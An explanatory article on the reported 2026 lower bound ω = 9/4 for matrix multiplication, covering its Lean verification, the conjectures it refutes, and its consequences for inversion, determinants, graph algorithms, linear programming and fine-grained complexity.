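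Using two checkers matters because Lean's kernel has had bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Kumar made it with AI's help, and it exploited an error in the kernel. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of a bug report on July 28, according to Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

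Comparator would not have caught this error using Lean's kernel alone. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the bug in Lean's kernel and a different one in nanoda, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) reports. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists fixes for several more kernel bugs.

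OpenAI's proof uses the later version 4.34.1, which includes these fixes. After the rebuild, the theorem could be wrong only if the proof relies on unknown bugs in both checkers or the formal statement doesn't mean what it appears to mean. The Lean proofs that several mathematicians released in October also support the upper bound.

None of this replaces human understanding of the argument. OpenAI's repository still lists the formalization's review status as "unchecked". Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, wrote about the October results in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes claims that Lean has verified, but considers doing so an appeal to authority, and would say "I know" only after studying a proof personally.

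### An added proof for Boolean circuits

OpenAI's Lean code states the theorem on lists only for tensor networks. The manuscript gives the translation to Boolean circuits in prose. *Go Check Yourself* contains a Lean proof of this step, which was run through the same two checkers.

The new proof starts from OpenAI's theorem on lists. For lists of 2^w words, or n bits in total, it shows that a circuit for element distinctness needs more than

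(n·w^η − 3n)/4

gates, for some η > 0 and all sufficiently large w. The constants are slightly weaker than those one can get by hand, but the bound grows just as fast. It covers circuits with all 16 kinds of two-input gate, and each gate's output may go to any number of places.

If a faulty definition allowed no circuit that solves a problem, any statement about every such circuit would be trivially true. To rule this out, Go Check Yourself also constructed a working circuit in Lean for every w ≥ 1. It compares each pair of words and has at most 4n² gates. For 1,024 words of 20 bits, that limit is about 1.7 billion gates, far more than sorting needs, but any working circuit is enough to show that the definition allows one.

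## Why did many experts expect the exponent to be 2, and which conjectures fall with that belief?

Cohn and Umans called ω = 2 "widely believed" in their 2003 paper *A Group-theoretic Approach to Fast Matrix Multiplication*, when the best upper bound was 2.376. Umans still hoped for 2 in 2021, telling Quanta Magazine, "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful." He added that scientific thinking and wishful thinking are hard to tell apart.

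### The evidence for 2

The upper bound fell steadily until 1990, and 2 was the only natural place for it to stop, because the output has n² entries. After 1990 the bound hardly moved from about 2.37. The barrier theorems explain this stall better than Maier's suggestion that the true exponent is not 2, since they limit the bounds the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor can give, whatever the value of ω. A different tensor brought the bound down to 9/4 within weeks.

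Nobody could prove a lower bound above 2 either. This was weak evidence that the exponent was 2, since lower bounds were just as poor for problems that almost everyone thought were hard, such as 3-SAT.

Polynomial multiplication offered a more concrete precedent. The schoolbook method takes n² multiplications for two polynomials with n coefficients each. In the early 1960s Anatoly Karatsuba lowered the exponent to log₂3, or about 1.585, by repeatedly halving the polynomials and using three products instead of four at each step. Splitting them into k parts and interpolating gives an exponent of log(2k−1)/log k, which is 1.465 for k = 3 and 1.149 for k = 100, and tends to 1 as k grows. The fast Fourier transform needs only about n log n operations, little more than the number of coefficients.

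Strassen's seven products for 2×2 matrices look like the counterpart of Karatsuba's three products for two-digit numbers. If larger matrix schemes had improved as larger versions of Karatsuba's method did, the matrix exponent would have tended to 2. Cohn and Umans built their approach on this analogy.

### The sceptics

Virginia Vassilevska Williams told Quanta Magazine in 2021 that she had once asked Strassen whether the exponent could reach 2, and that he answered "no, no, no, no, no". Yet in 1994 he had published a conjecture that implies ω = 2.

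Aaronson recalled on November 25, 2026, that over the decades he had often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" in ω = 2. He had objected each time because he saw no strong argument either for 2 or for a larger exponent.

Several researchers had turned the hope for 2 into precise statements that would have implied it. All of them are now known to be false, but two fell a decade before the exponent was known:

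| Statement that would give ω = 2 | Who and when | What refuted it |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups can avoid three disjoint subsets with equal sums | Coppersmith and Winograd, 1990 | A theorem on sunflowers, 2016 |
| Asymptotic rank conjecture | Strassen, 1994 | ω = 9/4, 2026 |
| Large "strong uniquely solvable puzzles" exist | Cohn, Kleinberg, Szegedy and Umans, 2005 | The cap set method, 2016 |
| Certain large families of pairs of subsets exist in commutative groups | Cohn, Kleinberg, Szegedy and Umans, 2005 | ω = 9/4, 2026 |

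### The asymptotic rank conjecture

A c×c×c tensor is concise if none of its legs can be shortened. Flattening shows that the asymptotic rank of such a tensor, the number of multiplications per level of nesting, is at least c. Strassen conjectured that it is exactly c for every concise tensor that is also tight, meaning that one can label the positions along each leg with different integers so that the three labels of every nonzero cell add up to zero.

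The tensor ⟨2,2,2⟩ meets both conditions. Each leg has four positions, and flattening gives rank 4 for each. To see that it is tight, use these labels:

- i − 2j for the entry A_ij
- 2j − 4k for B_jk
- 4k − i for C_ik

The four labels on each leg are different, and the three labels of any nonzero cell add up to zero, so the conjecture implies that ⟨2,2,2⟩ has asymptotic rank 4.

Its asymptotic rank is also 2^ω, by a theorem of Strassen's that holds over every field. If it were 4, then ω would be 2. Since ω = 9/4, the asymptotic rank is

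2^(9/4) ≈ 4.757,

and the conjecture is false over every field. Ten levels of nesting multiply matrices with 1,024 rows. At the conjectured rate this would take about 1.05 million multiplications, and at the true rate about 5.93 million.

The small Coppersmith–Winograd tensor with q = 2 is another counterexample. Its legs have length 3, but its asymptotic rank r must be larger than 3, because r = 3 would give ω = 2. The laser method's inequality, with ω = 9/4, α = 1 and q = 2, gives a lower bound on r. The entropy H is 0.918, so log₂r is at least 0.918 + 0.75, and r is at least 3.17.

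*The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected* (Vrana and Zuiddam, 2026) gives a more general form of the conjecture, from a 1997 textbook, that drops the tightness condition and covers every complex tensor with three legs. This form fails for almost all 4×4×4 tensors, not just for matrix multiplication. In 2025, Vrana, Zuiddam and three co-authors proved that the tensors of a given size with asymptotic rank at most r are the common zeros of finitely many polynomials. For r = 4.75, at least one of these polynomials is nonzero at ⟨2,2,2⟩, because ⟨2,2,2⟩ has a larger asymptotic rank. A polynomial that is nonzero somewhere is nonzero almost everywhere, so almost every complex 4×4×4 tensor has asymptotic rank above 4.75.

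The conjecture had looked plausible partly because flattening gives the exact asymptotic rank of many tensors, including those for polynomial multiplication. In October 2026 Zhou added an example close to matrix multiplication. A matrix product can be represented by a triangle, and replacing the triangle with n points and an index for every pair of points gives a tensor with n legs. If every index is a single bit, the base-2 logarithm of the asymptotic rank is at most n²/4, and flattening shows that it is at least n²/4 rounded down. These bounds agree for even n, so flattening is exact there. For n = 3 the bounds are 2 and 9/4, and OpenAI's theorem shows that the value is 9/4.

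The known spectral points also suggested that ω = 2. Vrana and Zuiddam note that if no others existed, both ω = 2 and the asymptotic rank conjecture would be true. Strassen had proved that the values spectral points assign to ⟨2,2,2⟩ fill the interval from 4 to 2^ω. This interval would contain only 4 if ω were 2, but with ω = 9/4 it extends to about 4.757.

The search for a lower exponent went on until shortly before OpenAI's lower bound. On November 2, 2026 Vrana and Zuiddam described how the interval might lead to an exponent below 9/4. Suppose one can reduce some collection of square matrix products, with sizes h₁, h₂, …, to another with sizes ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, in the limit of large powers. Then

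h₁^σ + h₂^σ + … ≤ ℓ₁^σ + ℓ₂^σ + …

must hold for every σ from 2 to ω. A reduction for which the inequality fails at σ = 2.2 would therefore prove ω < 2.2, even if the inequality holds again at 2.25. Three weeks later it was clear that no such reduction exists.

### The conflict with set cover

The set cover problem is to decide, given n elements and a collection of sets, whether at most t of the sets together contain all the elements. Dynamic programming over all subsets of the elements solves it in about 2ⁿ steps. According to the set cover conjecture, no algorithm is substantially faster, even when the sets are small. More precisely, for every ε > 0 there is a size k such that no algorithm solves the problem for sets of at most k elements in about (2 − ε)ⁿ steps.

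Björklund and Kaski (2023) showed in *The Asymptotic Rank Conjecture and the Set Cover Conjecture are not Both True* that the first conjecture would refute the second. They reduced set cover to three-way partitioning, the problem of choosing one set from each of three families so that every element lies in exactly one chosen set.

1. For a single element there are three possibilities, since it lies in the first, second or third set. They correspond to a 2×2×2 tensor with three ones. This is the tensor from the earlier example with rank 3 and border rank 2, apart from the order of its cells.
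2. For n elements, nest the tensor n times. Border rank 2 means about 2ⁿ multiplications. The legs also have length 2ⁿ, so the full tensor allows nothing better.
3. Take the elements in groups of three. Each group has an 8×8×8 tensor with 27 ones. Delete three of the ones in such a way that the rest fits into a 7×7×7 tensor, which is concise and tight. If the asymptotic rank conjecture holds, it costs about 7 multiplications instead of 8.
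4. The damaged tensor misses some partitions. Shuffle the input at random, so that any given partition survives with a probability of about 24/27 per group, and make up for the losses by repeating the procedure.

The work per group is then 7 · 27/24 = 7.875, which is less than 8. Björklund and Kaski did not try to optimise this, and their partitioning algorithm takes about (2 − 1/100,000)ⁿ steps.

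Under the same assumption, Pratt (2023), in *A stronger connection between the asymptotic rank conjecture and the set cover conjecture*, reduced the number of steps to about 1.89ⁿ. For n = 100, that is nearly 300 times fewer than 2ⁿ. Björklund and Kaski also found an algorithm faster than 2ⁿ for deciding whether a network of one-way streets has a round trip that visits every junction exactly once. *Fast Deterministic Chromatic Number under the Asymptotic Rank Conjecture* (2024) removed the randomness and extended the method to larger sets and to colouring graphs.

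These implications remain correct, but their premise is false, so no algorithms follow from them. Refuting the asymptotic rank conjecture does not prove the set cover conjecture. Björklund and Kaski's argument depends only on the asymptotic rank of the 7×7×7 tensor, which the value of ω does not determine. By the count above, any rate below 64/9 (about 7.11) would still refute the set cover conjecture.

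Pratt also pointed out that if the set cover conjecture is true, a certain family of tensors with legs of length N must have asymptotic rank above N^1.08. In 2023 that was a reason to doubt the conjecture, since nobody had proved such growth for any tensor of this kind. Matrix multiplication is now an example, because the legs of ⟨n,n,n⟩ have length N = n² and its asymptotic rank is n^(9/4), or N^1.125.

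### Matrix products inside groups

Cohn and Umans tried to prove ω = 2 using group theory. A group is a set of objects that can be multiplied and inverted, such as the permutations of a list. An element of its group algebra assigns a number to each member of the group. The product of two such assignments, a and b, gives each member f the sum of a_g·b_h over all pairs g, h with gh = f. If the group consists of the powers of a single element, this is polynomial multiplication, except that exponents wrap around to 0 when they reach the size of the group.

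To embed a matrix product AB, we label the rows and columns with elements of three sets S, T and U in a group. We place A_st at the element s⁻¹t and B_tu at t⁻¹u. Multiplying these two elements cancels t, so the product of the entries lands at s⁻¹u, the position for entry (s, u) of AB. Products that don't contribute to that entry must not land there. A condition that Cohn and Umans call the triple product property ensures this. It requires that if q₁q₂q₃ = 1, where each qᵢ is a quotient of two elements from the i-th set, then all three quotients are 1.

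In place of the Fourier transform there is a theorem from representation theory. Over the complex numbers, every finite group algebra splits into separate products of square matrices with sizes d₁, d₂, …, called the character degrees, and the sum of their squares is the size |G| of the group. If G supports n×n matrix multiplication in this way, then

n^ω ≤ d₁^ω + d₂^ω + …

A useful bound on ω needs a small group with small degrees. In commutative groups all degrees are 1, but such a group needs at least n³ elements for a single n×n product, so it only gives ω ≤ 3. A 2×2 product would therefore need a commutative group with at least eight elements, but the group of permutations of three objects supports it with six, using three subgroups, each generated by swapping one pair of objects. The degrees of this group are 1, 1 and 2, so the inequality becomes 2^ω ≤ 1 + 1 + 2^ω. This is always true,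 so it gives no bound on ω, because the method has reduced a 2×2 product to another 2×2 product and two extra multiplications.

Cohn and Umans extended this example to the permutations of dots in a triangular array, where each subgroup moves dots only along lines parallel to one side. As the array grows, |G| is a power of n whose exponent tends to 2. They proved that for groups this small, even a weak upper bound on the largest degree would give ω = 2.

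With ω = 9/4, such control is impossible. Let D be the largest degree. Each term d^(9/4) equals d² · d^(1/4), and the squares add up to |G|, so

n^(9/4) ≤ D^(1/4) · |G|, and therefore D ≥ n⁹/|G|⁴.

If |G| is about n², then D is at least about n, and it is at most about n because D² ≤ |G|. So every group of nearly the smallest possible size turns an n×n product into a problem that contains a product of almost the same size, as in the example with three objects. If the degrees are bounded instead, the group must have at least on the order of n^(9/4) elements.

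### Puzzles, cap sets and sunflowers

*Group-theoretic Algorithms for Matrix Multiplication* (Cohn, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2005) gave the first group-based algorithms to beat the schoolbook method, with exponents down to 2.41. These algorithms used wreath products, which combine several copies of one group with the permutations of those copies. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the simultaneous triple product property, which later constructions use to embed several independent matrix products in one group.

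This makes commutative groups useful again. If such a group holds s independent n×n products, its size is at least s·n², because the entries need separate places. A group whose size is close to that minimum would give ω = 2. Cohn and colleagues made two conjectures about how to reach ω = 2.

Their combinatorial conjecture concerns puzzles made from strings of k digits, each 1, 2 or 3. Each string splits into three pieces, one for the positions of its 1s, one for its 2s and one for its 3s. The puzzle is uniquely solvable if every attempt to build a full set of rows by mixing pieces from different strings makes two pieces overlap somewhere. It is strong if, in every such attempt, some position is covered by exactly two pieces. Uniquely solvable puzzles can have about 1.89ᵏ strings, and the conjecture was that strong ones can be equally large.

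Work on cap sets refuted this in 2016. A cap set is a collection of strings of digits modulo 3 in which no three different strings add up to zero. Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved that a cap set of strings of length m contains at most about 2.756^m of the 3^m possible strings. *On cap sets and the group-theoretic approach to matrix multiplication* connects this problem to the 2005 conjectures through earlier work by Noga Alon, Amir Shpilka and Umans.

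As in the irreversibility argument against the laser method, each n×n product yields about n² separate multiplications. A commutative group G close to the size limit would therefore contain almost |G| separate multiplications. These correspond to triples x, y, z that add up to zero, where no sum x + y + z that mixes elements from different triples is zero. For strings of digits modulo 3, the cap set method allows at most about |G|^0.923 such triples. A similar limit holds in every family of commutative groups where adding a fixed number of copies of any element gives zero.

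These results did not refute the algebraic conjecture, because it also allows commutative groups without this restriction, such as the integers modulo a large number. The conjecture requires many pairs of large subsets with strict limits on which sums may coincide. In *Which groups are amenable to proving exponent two for matrix multiplication?*, Blasiak, Church and colleagues (2017) still described the group-theoretic framework as conjecturally strong enough to prove ω = 2, and turned to non-commutative groups. OpenAI's theorem rules out such a proof for all groups. In the commutative case, a group needs at least s·n^(9/4) elements to support s independent n×n products, which is n^(1/4) times the old lower bound.

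In 1990, Coppersmith and Winograd asked about sets S in a commutative group G for which no three disjoint subsets of S, not all empty, have the same sum. The numbers 1 to 6 don't have this property, because 1 + 6, 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 are all 7. The powers 1, 2, 4, …, 2^(m−1) have it in the integers modulo 2^m, since all their subsets have different sums, but G then has 2^|S| elements. Coppersmith and Winograd showed that ω = 2 would follow if log₂|G| could be an arbitrarily small fraction of |S| for such sets.

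That is impossible because of sunflowers. Three sets form a sunflower if any element that lies in two of them also lies in the third, like {1,2,5}, {1,2,6} and {1,2,7}. The set S has 2^|S| subsets but only |G| possible sums, so at least 2^|S|/|G| subsets have the same sum. If three of them form a sunflower, removing their common elements leaves three disjoint sets with equal sums. Eric Naslund and Will Sawin proved in 2016 that a sunflower-free family of subsets of S has at most about 1.89^|S| members. If no three subsets with the same sum form a sunflower, |G| must be at least about (2/1.89)^|S|, or 1.058^|S|, so log₂|G| must be at least about 8 percent of |S|.

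## What changes for linear algebra, graph algorithms and complexity theory?

Many algorithms have running times that contain ω, and since November 24 each of these formulas has had a definite value. For some problems, such as inverting a matrix or computing a determinant, that value cannot be improved, because any faster method would also multiply matrices faster. For others, such as finding a triangle in a graph, it is only the speed of the best known algorithm, and Maier notes that a different kind of algorithm may be faster.

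### Inverses, determinants and factorisations

A fast way to invert matrices is also a fast way to multiply them. To multiply two n×n matrices A and B, we can place them in a 3n×3n matrix made of nine blocks, where I is the identity matrix:

- The matrix has the block rows (I, A, 0), (0, I, B) and (0, 0, I).
- Its inverse has the block rows (I, −A, AB), (0, I, −B) and (0, 0, I).

The product AB appears in the corner of the inverse. Tripling the size of a matrix multiplies the number of operations needed to invert it by only a constant factor (about 12 if the exponent is 2.25), so inversion cannot have a lower exponent than multiplication.

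Fast multiplication also gives fast inversion. Cut a matrix M into quarters, with P and Q in the top row and R and S in the bottom row:

1. Invert P.
2. Compute T = S − RP⁻¹Q and invert it.
3. The top row of M⁻¹ consists of P⁻¹ + P⁻¹QT⁻¹RP⁻¹ and −P⁻¹QT⁻¹. The bottom row consists of −T⁻¹RP⁻¹ and T⁻¹.

If we reuse intermediate results such as P⁻¹Q, this takes six multiplications of half-size matrices. We can invert P and T in the same way. Each further level has twice as many inversions, but each multiplication takes about 4.76 times fewer operations, so each level takes less work than the one before. If one multiplication of n×n matrices takes K·n^2.25 operations, all the multiplications in the inversion together take about 2.2 times as many.

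The method fails if P has no inverse, as in the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). For real matrices, we can avoid this by inverting MᵀM instead, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. The blocks to invert then always have inverses, and M⁻¹ = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ.

The same recursion gives the determinant, because det M = det P · det T. A 1983 theorem of Walter Baur and Volker Strassen shows that computing the determinant, a single number, has the same exponent as computing the whole inverse. Their method turns a circuit for one expression into a circuit for all its partial derivatives. It adds at most four steps for each original step, as Chen explains.

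For the 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc. Its derivatives with respect to a, b, c and d are d, −c, −b and a. Dividing these by ad − bc gives the four entries of the inverse. The same is true for every size, so a fast circuit for determinants gives a fast circuit for inverses, and therefore for products.

LU factorisation writes a matrix, after swapping rows if necessary, as a product LU. L has ones on its diagonal and zeros above it, and U has zeros below its diagonal. The determinant is the product of the diagonal entries of U, up to a sign, so factoring a matrix can't have a lower exponent than computing its determinant. A recursion on quarters again gives the matching upper bound, so all three problems have exponent exactly 9/4.

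*Asteroidal Triples and Friends in (Likely Necessary) Matrix Multiplication Time* (Nogler, Totschnig and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lists solving a single system of linear equations, Mx = b, among the problems that reduce to matrix multiplication, so n^2.25 operations are enough. But the reductions above don't give a matching lower bound for this problem. Inverting M means solving n systems with the same M, one for each column of the inverse. Even if a single system took only n² operations, solving n of them separately would take n³, which does not contradict ω = 9/4.

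Many systems already take less work to solve approximately. Iterative methods such as conjugate gradients multiply M by one vector at each step, which takes about n² operations, and well-behaved matrices need few steps.

### Checking a product is as hard as computing it

Suppose someone supplies a matrix C and says that it equals AB. Rūsiņš Freivalds found in the 1970s that one can check this with far fewer operations than it takes to compute AB:

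1. Choose a column r of n random zeros and ones.
2. Compute Br, and then A(Br).
3. Compute Cr and compare.

This takes three products of a matrix and a vector, or about 6n² operations. The two results always agree if C is correct, and agree with probability at most 1/2 if it is wrong. To see why, take a nonzero entry d of AB − C and fix all of r except the bit that multiplies d. Switching that bit from 0 to 1 changes the entry of (AB − C)r in d's row by d, so that entry can be zero for at most one of the two choices.

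In Chen's example, A and B are both the 2×2 identity matrix, and both rows of C are (0, 1), so AB − C has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). The choices r = (1, 1) and r = (0, 0) miss the error, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) reveal it. The probability that twenty independent rounds all miss an error is less than one in a million.

In November 2026 Chen proved that no method without randomness can do as well. The theorem concerns exact arithmetic with real numbers, where each operation, comparison or sign test counts as one step. Any deterministic method that gives the right answer for all A, B and C takes at least a constant times n^ω steps, and so at least a constant times n^2.25. Computing AB and comparing it with C entry by entry achieves this exponent, so deterministic checking has the same exponent as multiplication.

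A checker's only output is yes or no, so the proof has to recover a matrix product from the steps that lead to "yes":

1. Take a correct triple A, B, C and follow the checker until it accepts. Some of its tests give exactly zero. If the input changes slightly but those tests still give zero, the checker takes the same path and accepts again. The zero tests are therefore equations that determine C from A and B.
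2. Change A by tU and B by sV, where t and s are small numbers. As in the earlier argument about circuits, the part of the new product with ts is UV.
3. Find that part by differentiating the equations, once with respect to t and once with respect to s. With the method of Baur and Strassen, this takes a number of multiplications proportional to the number of steps of the checker.

Step 3 can fail if the equations are degenerate. A checker for c = ab might compute (c − ab)² and test whether it is zero. Differentiating this equation at c = ab gives only 0 = 0, which gives no information about the product. Chen therefore sums the squares of all the test values, which here gives (c − ab)⁴, and minimises (c − ab)⁴ − wc for a small number w. The minimum is at c = ab + ∛(w/4), which differs from ab by a constant, so the part with ts is unchanged.

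In general, the difference also depends on the inputs and vanishes only as w goes to zero. The argument therefore bounds the border rank, which allows such approximations. If a checker takes s steps, the border rank of n×n matrix multiplication is at most 30s. By OpenAI's theorem, the border rank is at least n^(9/4), so s is at least n^(9/4)/30. The factor of 30 makes this bound weak for ordinary sizes, since it exceeds n² only when n is above 810,000.

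The result proves a gap between deterministic and randomised computation in this model. The input consists of N = 3n² numbers. Freivalds' check takes a constant times N steps, while a deterministic check needs at least on the order of N^(9/8). In 1992 Peter Bürgisser, Marek Karpinski and Thomas Lickteig proved a gap of only a logarithmic factor for another problem and posed the question about matrix products in the same report. Deterministic checking still takes only polynomial time, so Chen's theorem does not show that randomness makes an otherwise infeasible problem feasible.

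The same gap holds for a simple kind of polynomial identity testing, the problem of deciding whether a formula is zero for all values of its variables. If x and y are lists of n variables, the expression xᵀABy − xᵀCy is zero for all x and y exactly when AB = C. A deterministic test of such formulas therefore also needs at least on the order of N^(9/8) steps.

Chen's argument uses calculus and covers real and complex numbers. For matrices over the integers modulo a fixed prime, the question remains open.

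### Triangles and cliques

Graph algorithms use matrix multiplication to count connections. The adjacency matrix of a graph has a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins vertices i and j, and a 0 otherwise. The entry in row i and column j of its square is the number of common neighbours of i and j. If an edge also joins i and j, each common neighbour forms a triangle with them.

Squaring a graph's adjacency matrix and adding up the entries for all joined pairs of vertices counts each triangle six times. Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh reported this method in 1978. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (Alman, Li and colleagues, 2026) now puts its running time at about n^2.25 for a graph with n vertices, compared with about n³ for trying all sets of three vertices.

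For graphs with few edges, it is better to measure the running time by the number of edges, m. Noga Alon, Raphael Yuster and Uri Zwick combined two methods in the 1990s:

- **Vertices with at most D edges.** For each edge at such a vertex, go through the vertex's other neighbours and check whether they complete a triangle. This takes at most about mD steps.
- **Vertices with more than D edges.** There are fewer than 2m/D of them, because each edge has only two ends. Look for triangles among them with matrix multiplication, which takes about (2m/D)^2.25 steps.

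The two parts take about the same time when D = m^(5/13), which gives a total time of about m^(18/13), or m^1.385. For a million edges, D is about 203, and fewer than 10,000 vertices can have more than D edges. With schoolbook multiplication in the second part, the total time would be m^1.5.

A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to each other. To find cliques of six vertices, Jaroslav Nešetřil and Svatopluk Poljak's 1985 method builds a new graph with one vertex for every edge of the old one. It joins two new vertices if their four old vertices form a clique. A triangle in the new graph is a clique of six in the old one. The new graph has at most about n² vertices, so finding a triangle takes about n^4.5 steps instead of n⁶. When k is divisible by 3, the same method finds cliques of k vertices in about n^(ωk/3), or n^(0.75k), steps.

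### Shortest paths and linear programs

A method Raimund Seidel published in the 1990s finds the distances between all pairs of vertices in an unweighted, undirected graph in about n^ω steps, which is now n^2.25. Directed graphs take longer, and the best known method for them is Zwick's, which multiplies rectangular matrices.

Zwick's algorithm finds longer and longer paths in rounds. In one of these rounds it looks for shortest paths of up to ℓ edges:

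1. Choose about n/ℓ vertices at random, times a logarithmic factor. With high probability, every path of nearly ℓ edges has one of them near its middle.
2. Split each path at such a vertex. Earlier rounds have already found the lengths of both parts.
3. For each pair of vertices, find the smallest sum of two such lengths.

Step 3 resembles multiplying an n×(n/ℓ) matrix by an (n/ℓ)×n matrix, except that entries are added instead of multiplied, and the minimum replaces the sum. Doing this directly takes n³/ℓ operations. Another method writes each length d as a power x^d, so that multiplication adds the lengths, and takes about ℓ ordinary matrix products of the same shape.

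Direct calculation is fast for large ℓ, and matrix multiplication is faster for small ℓ. If n/ℓ = n^k with k between 1/2 and 1, matrix multiplication takes about n^(2+1/(4k)) steps by the rectangular bounds. This rises from n^2.25 at k = 1 to n^2.5 at k = 1/2. For k ≤ 1/2, direct calculation takes at most n^2.5 steps, so the whole algorithm takes about n^2.5 steps.

At ℓ = √n, this algorithm multiplies an n×√n matrix by a √n×n matrix. The exponent of that product, ω(1,1/2,1), is already 2, the lowest possible value, so the algorithm would not be faster even if ω were 2. The bounds from before autumn 2026 gave n^2.5275, according to Nogler and colleagues.

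Linear programming asks for the best value of a linear expression under linear constraints. In 2018 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song gave an algorithm for programs with n variables that takes about

n^ω + n^(2.5−α/2) + n^(2+1/6)

steps, times a factor that depends on the accuracy. Here α is the rectangular constant discussed earlier. Since it is at least 1/2, the second term is at most n^2.25. The first is also n^2.25, and the third is smaller, so the total is about n^2.25. Without the new bound on α, the second term would still be about n^2.339, even with ω = 9/4.

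The next table compares the exponents of these running times. It also includes the max-min product, which replaces multiplication with the minimum and addition with the maximum. If a route is only as wide as its narrowest part, this product gives the width of the widest two-step route between each pair of places.

| Task | Running time | Exponent with ω < 2.371177 | Exponent with ω = 9/4 | Exponent if ω were 2 |
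|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, n vertices | n^ω | 2.3712 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Triangle, m edges | m^(2ω/(ω+1)) | 1.4067 | 1.3846 | 1.3333 |
| Clique of six vertices | n^(2ω) | 4.7424 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Max-min product | n^((3+ω)/2) | 2.6856 | 2.625 | 2.5 |
| Shortest paths, directed and unweighted | Zwick's method | 2.5275 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Linear programming | Cohen, Lee and Song's method | 2.3712 | 2.25 | 2.1667 |

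None of the exponents for ω = 9/4 comes with a matching lower bound.

### Why the lower bound does not cover ordinary computers

The lower bound ω ≥ 9/4 applies to circuits that compute the matrix product as an exact polynomial over a field. Finding a triangle in a graph requires much less. The method only has to determine whether two vertices have a common neighbour, not how many they have, and it only has to work for matrices of zeros and ones.

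The Boolean matrix product of two 0-1 matrices A and B has a 1 in row i and column j exactly when A_ik and B_kj are both 1 for some k. It can be computed by multiplying the matrices as whole numbers and replacing every positive entry with 1, so n^2.25 is an upper bound on the running time. But no known method turns a fast algorithm for Boolean products into one for products over a field.

An ordinary computer can also do things that an arithmetic circuit cannot. It can pack 64 zeros and ones into one machine word and combine two such words with a single instruction. It can store the answers to small subproblems in a table and skip work that depends on an entry that turns out to be zero.

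Techniques based on bit operations have not by themselves lowered the exponent below 3. *Combinatorial Boolean Matrix Multiplication in n³/2^Ω(√log n) Time* (2026) has the current type of bound in its title. "Combinatorial" loosely means that the method avoids the algebraic cancellation on which Strassen's scheme depends. The divisor in the bound grows faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any power of n. So there is no sign that bit operations alone can beat n^2.25, but also no proof that they can't, either alone or combined with algebra.

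Such a proof would require a very strong bound on Boolean circuits. Two n×n matrices of zeros and ones contain N = 2n² bits, so a lower bound of n^2.25 gates is on the order of N^1.125. For large N, this is far above the N(log N)^η gates that OpenAI's theorem on lists implies for element distinctness.

One algebraic version of the triangle problem has exponent exactly 9/4. This version asks for the weighted count of triangles, which is the sum of x_ij·y_jk·z_ki over all i, j and k. The derivative of this polynomial with respect to z_ki is the entry of XY in row i and column k. By the Baur–Strassen theorem, any arithmetic circuit for the polynomial can be converted into a circuit of about the same size that computes all of XY. Any faster algorithm for finding triangles must therefore avoid computing this polynomial.

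### Hypotheses that contain ω

Fine-grained complexity theory studies the exact exponents of problems that are already solvable in polynomial time. Since unconditional lower bounds are so hard to prove, its results usually start from a hypothesis about one well-studied problem. Several of these hypotheses contain ω:

- **Triangle detection:** deciding whether a graph contains a triangle takes about n^ω steps.
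- **Simplicial vertex:** so does deciding whether some vertex has neighbours that are all joined to each other.
- **Dominated vertex:** so does deciding whether all neighbours of some vertex are also neighbours of one other vertex.
- **Cliques:** for k divisible by 3, finding a clique of k vertices takes about n^(ωk/3) steps.

Nogler and colleagues state the first three hypotheses for a computer that handles words of about log n bits. In October 2026 they used these hypotheses to show that some new algorithms are probably optimal. One looks for an asteroidal triple, a set of three vertices, no two of them adjacent, in which each pair is connected by a path that avoids the third vertex and its neighbours. The best earlier method took about n^2.82 steps. The new one takes n^ω, and any faster algorithm would also speed up triangle detection.

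With ω = 9/4, the first three hypotheses mean that these problems take n^(1/4) times longer than reading the graph. Nobody has proved this. If ω had been 2, the hypotheses would have been almost trivial, because a program may need to look at all of the roughly n²/2 possible edges anyway. An algorithm that finds triangles in n^2.2 steps would refute the first hypothesis without contradicting OpenAI's theorem.

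Some problems seem to lie strictly between n^ω and n³. For many of them, such as the max-min product, the best known algorithms take n^((3+ω)/2) time. That exponent is now 0.375 above ω, compared with 0.5 if ω had been 2. For shortest paths with arbitrary weights, the best known exponent is still 3, and the conjecture that it can't be lowered doesn't depend on the value of ω.

In November, Alman and colleagues refuted a related hypothesis about finding hypercliques. The simplest case concerns hypergraphs whose edges each join three vertices instead of two. A hyperclique of size four is a set of four vertices in which every three form an edge. In 2018, Andrea Lincoln, Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams conjectured that no algorithm finds these with an exponent below 4. For every larger size k, with edges of k − 1 vertices, they conjectured that no algorithm has an exponent below k. Alman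 and colleagues refuted all these cases with algorithms that take about n^(k−ε) steps, where ε is a tiny positive number that depends on k. ChatGPT 6 Pro obtained the main result.

The conjecture had seemed plausible because the tensor for this problem has k legs and rank about n^k, which leaves no room for a saving like Strassen's. However, rank limits the size of circuits only for tensors with three legs. Alman and colleagues illustrate this with the product of two inner products,

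(x₁z₁ + … + xₙzₙ)(y₁w₁ + … + yₙwₙ),

which has four legs. Its rank is n², but 2n + 1 multiplications are enough if one computes the two sums first and then multiplies them. Matrix multiplication has only three legs, so this kind of saving cannot bring its exponent below 9/4.

The hyperclique algorithm also gives a faster method for Max-kSAT, the problem of satisfying as many conditions as possible when each involves at most k variables. For n variables, this method takes fewer than 2^((1−δ)n) steps, ignoring a factor polynomial in the input size, where δ is a small positive number that depends on k.

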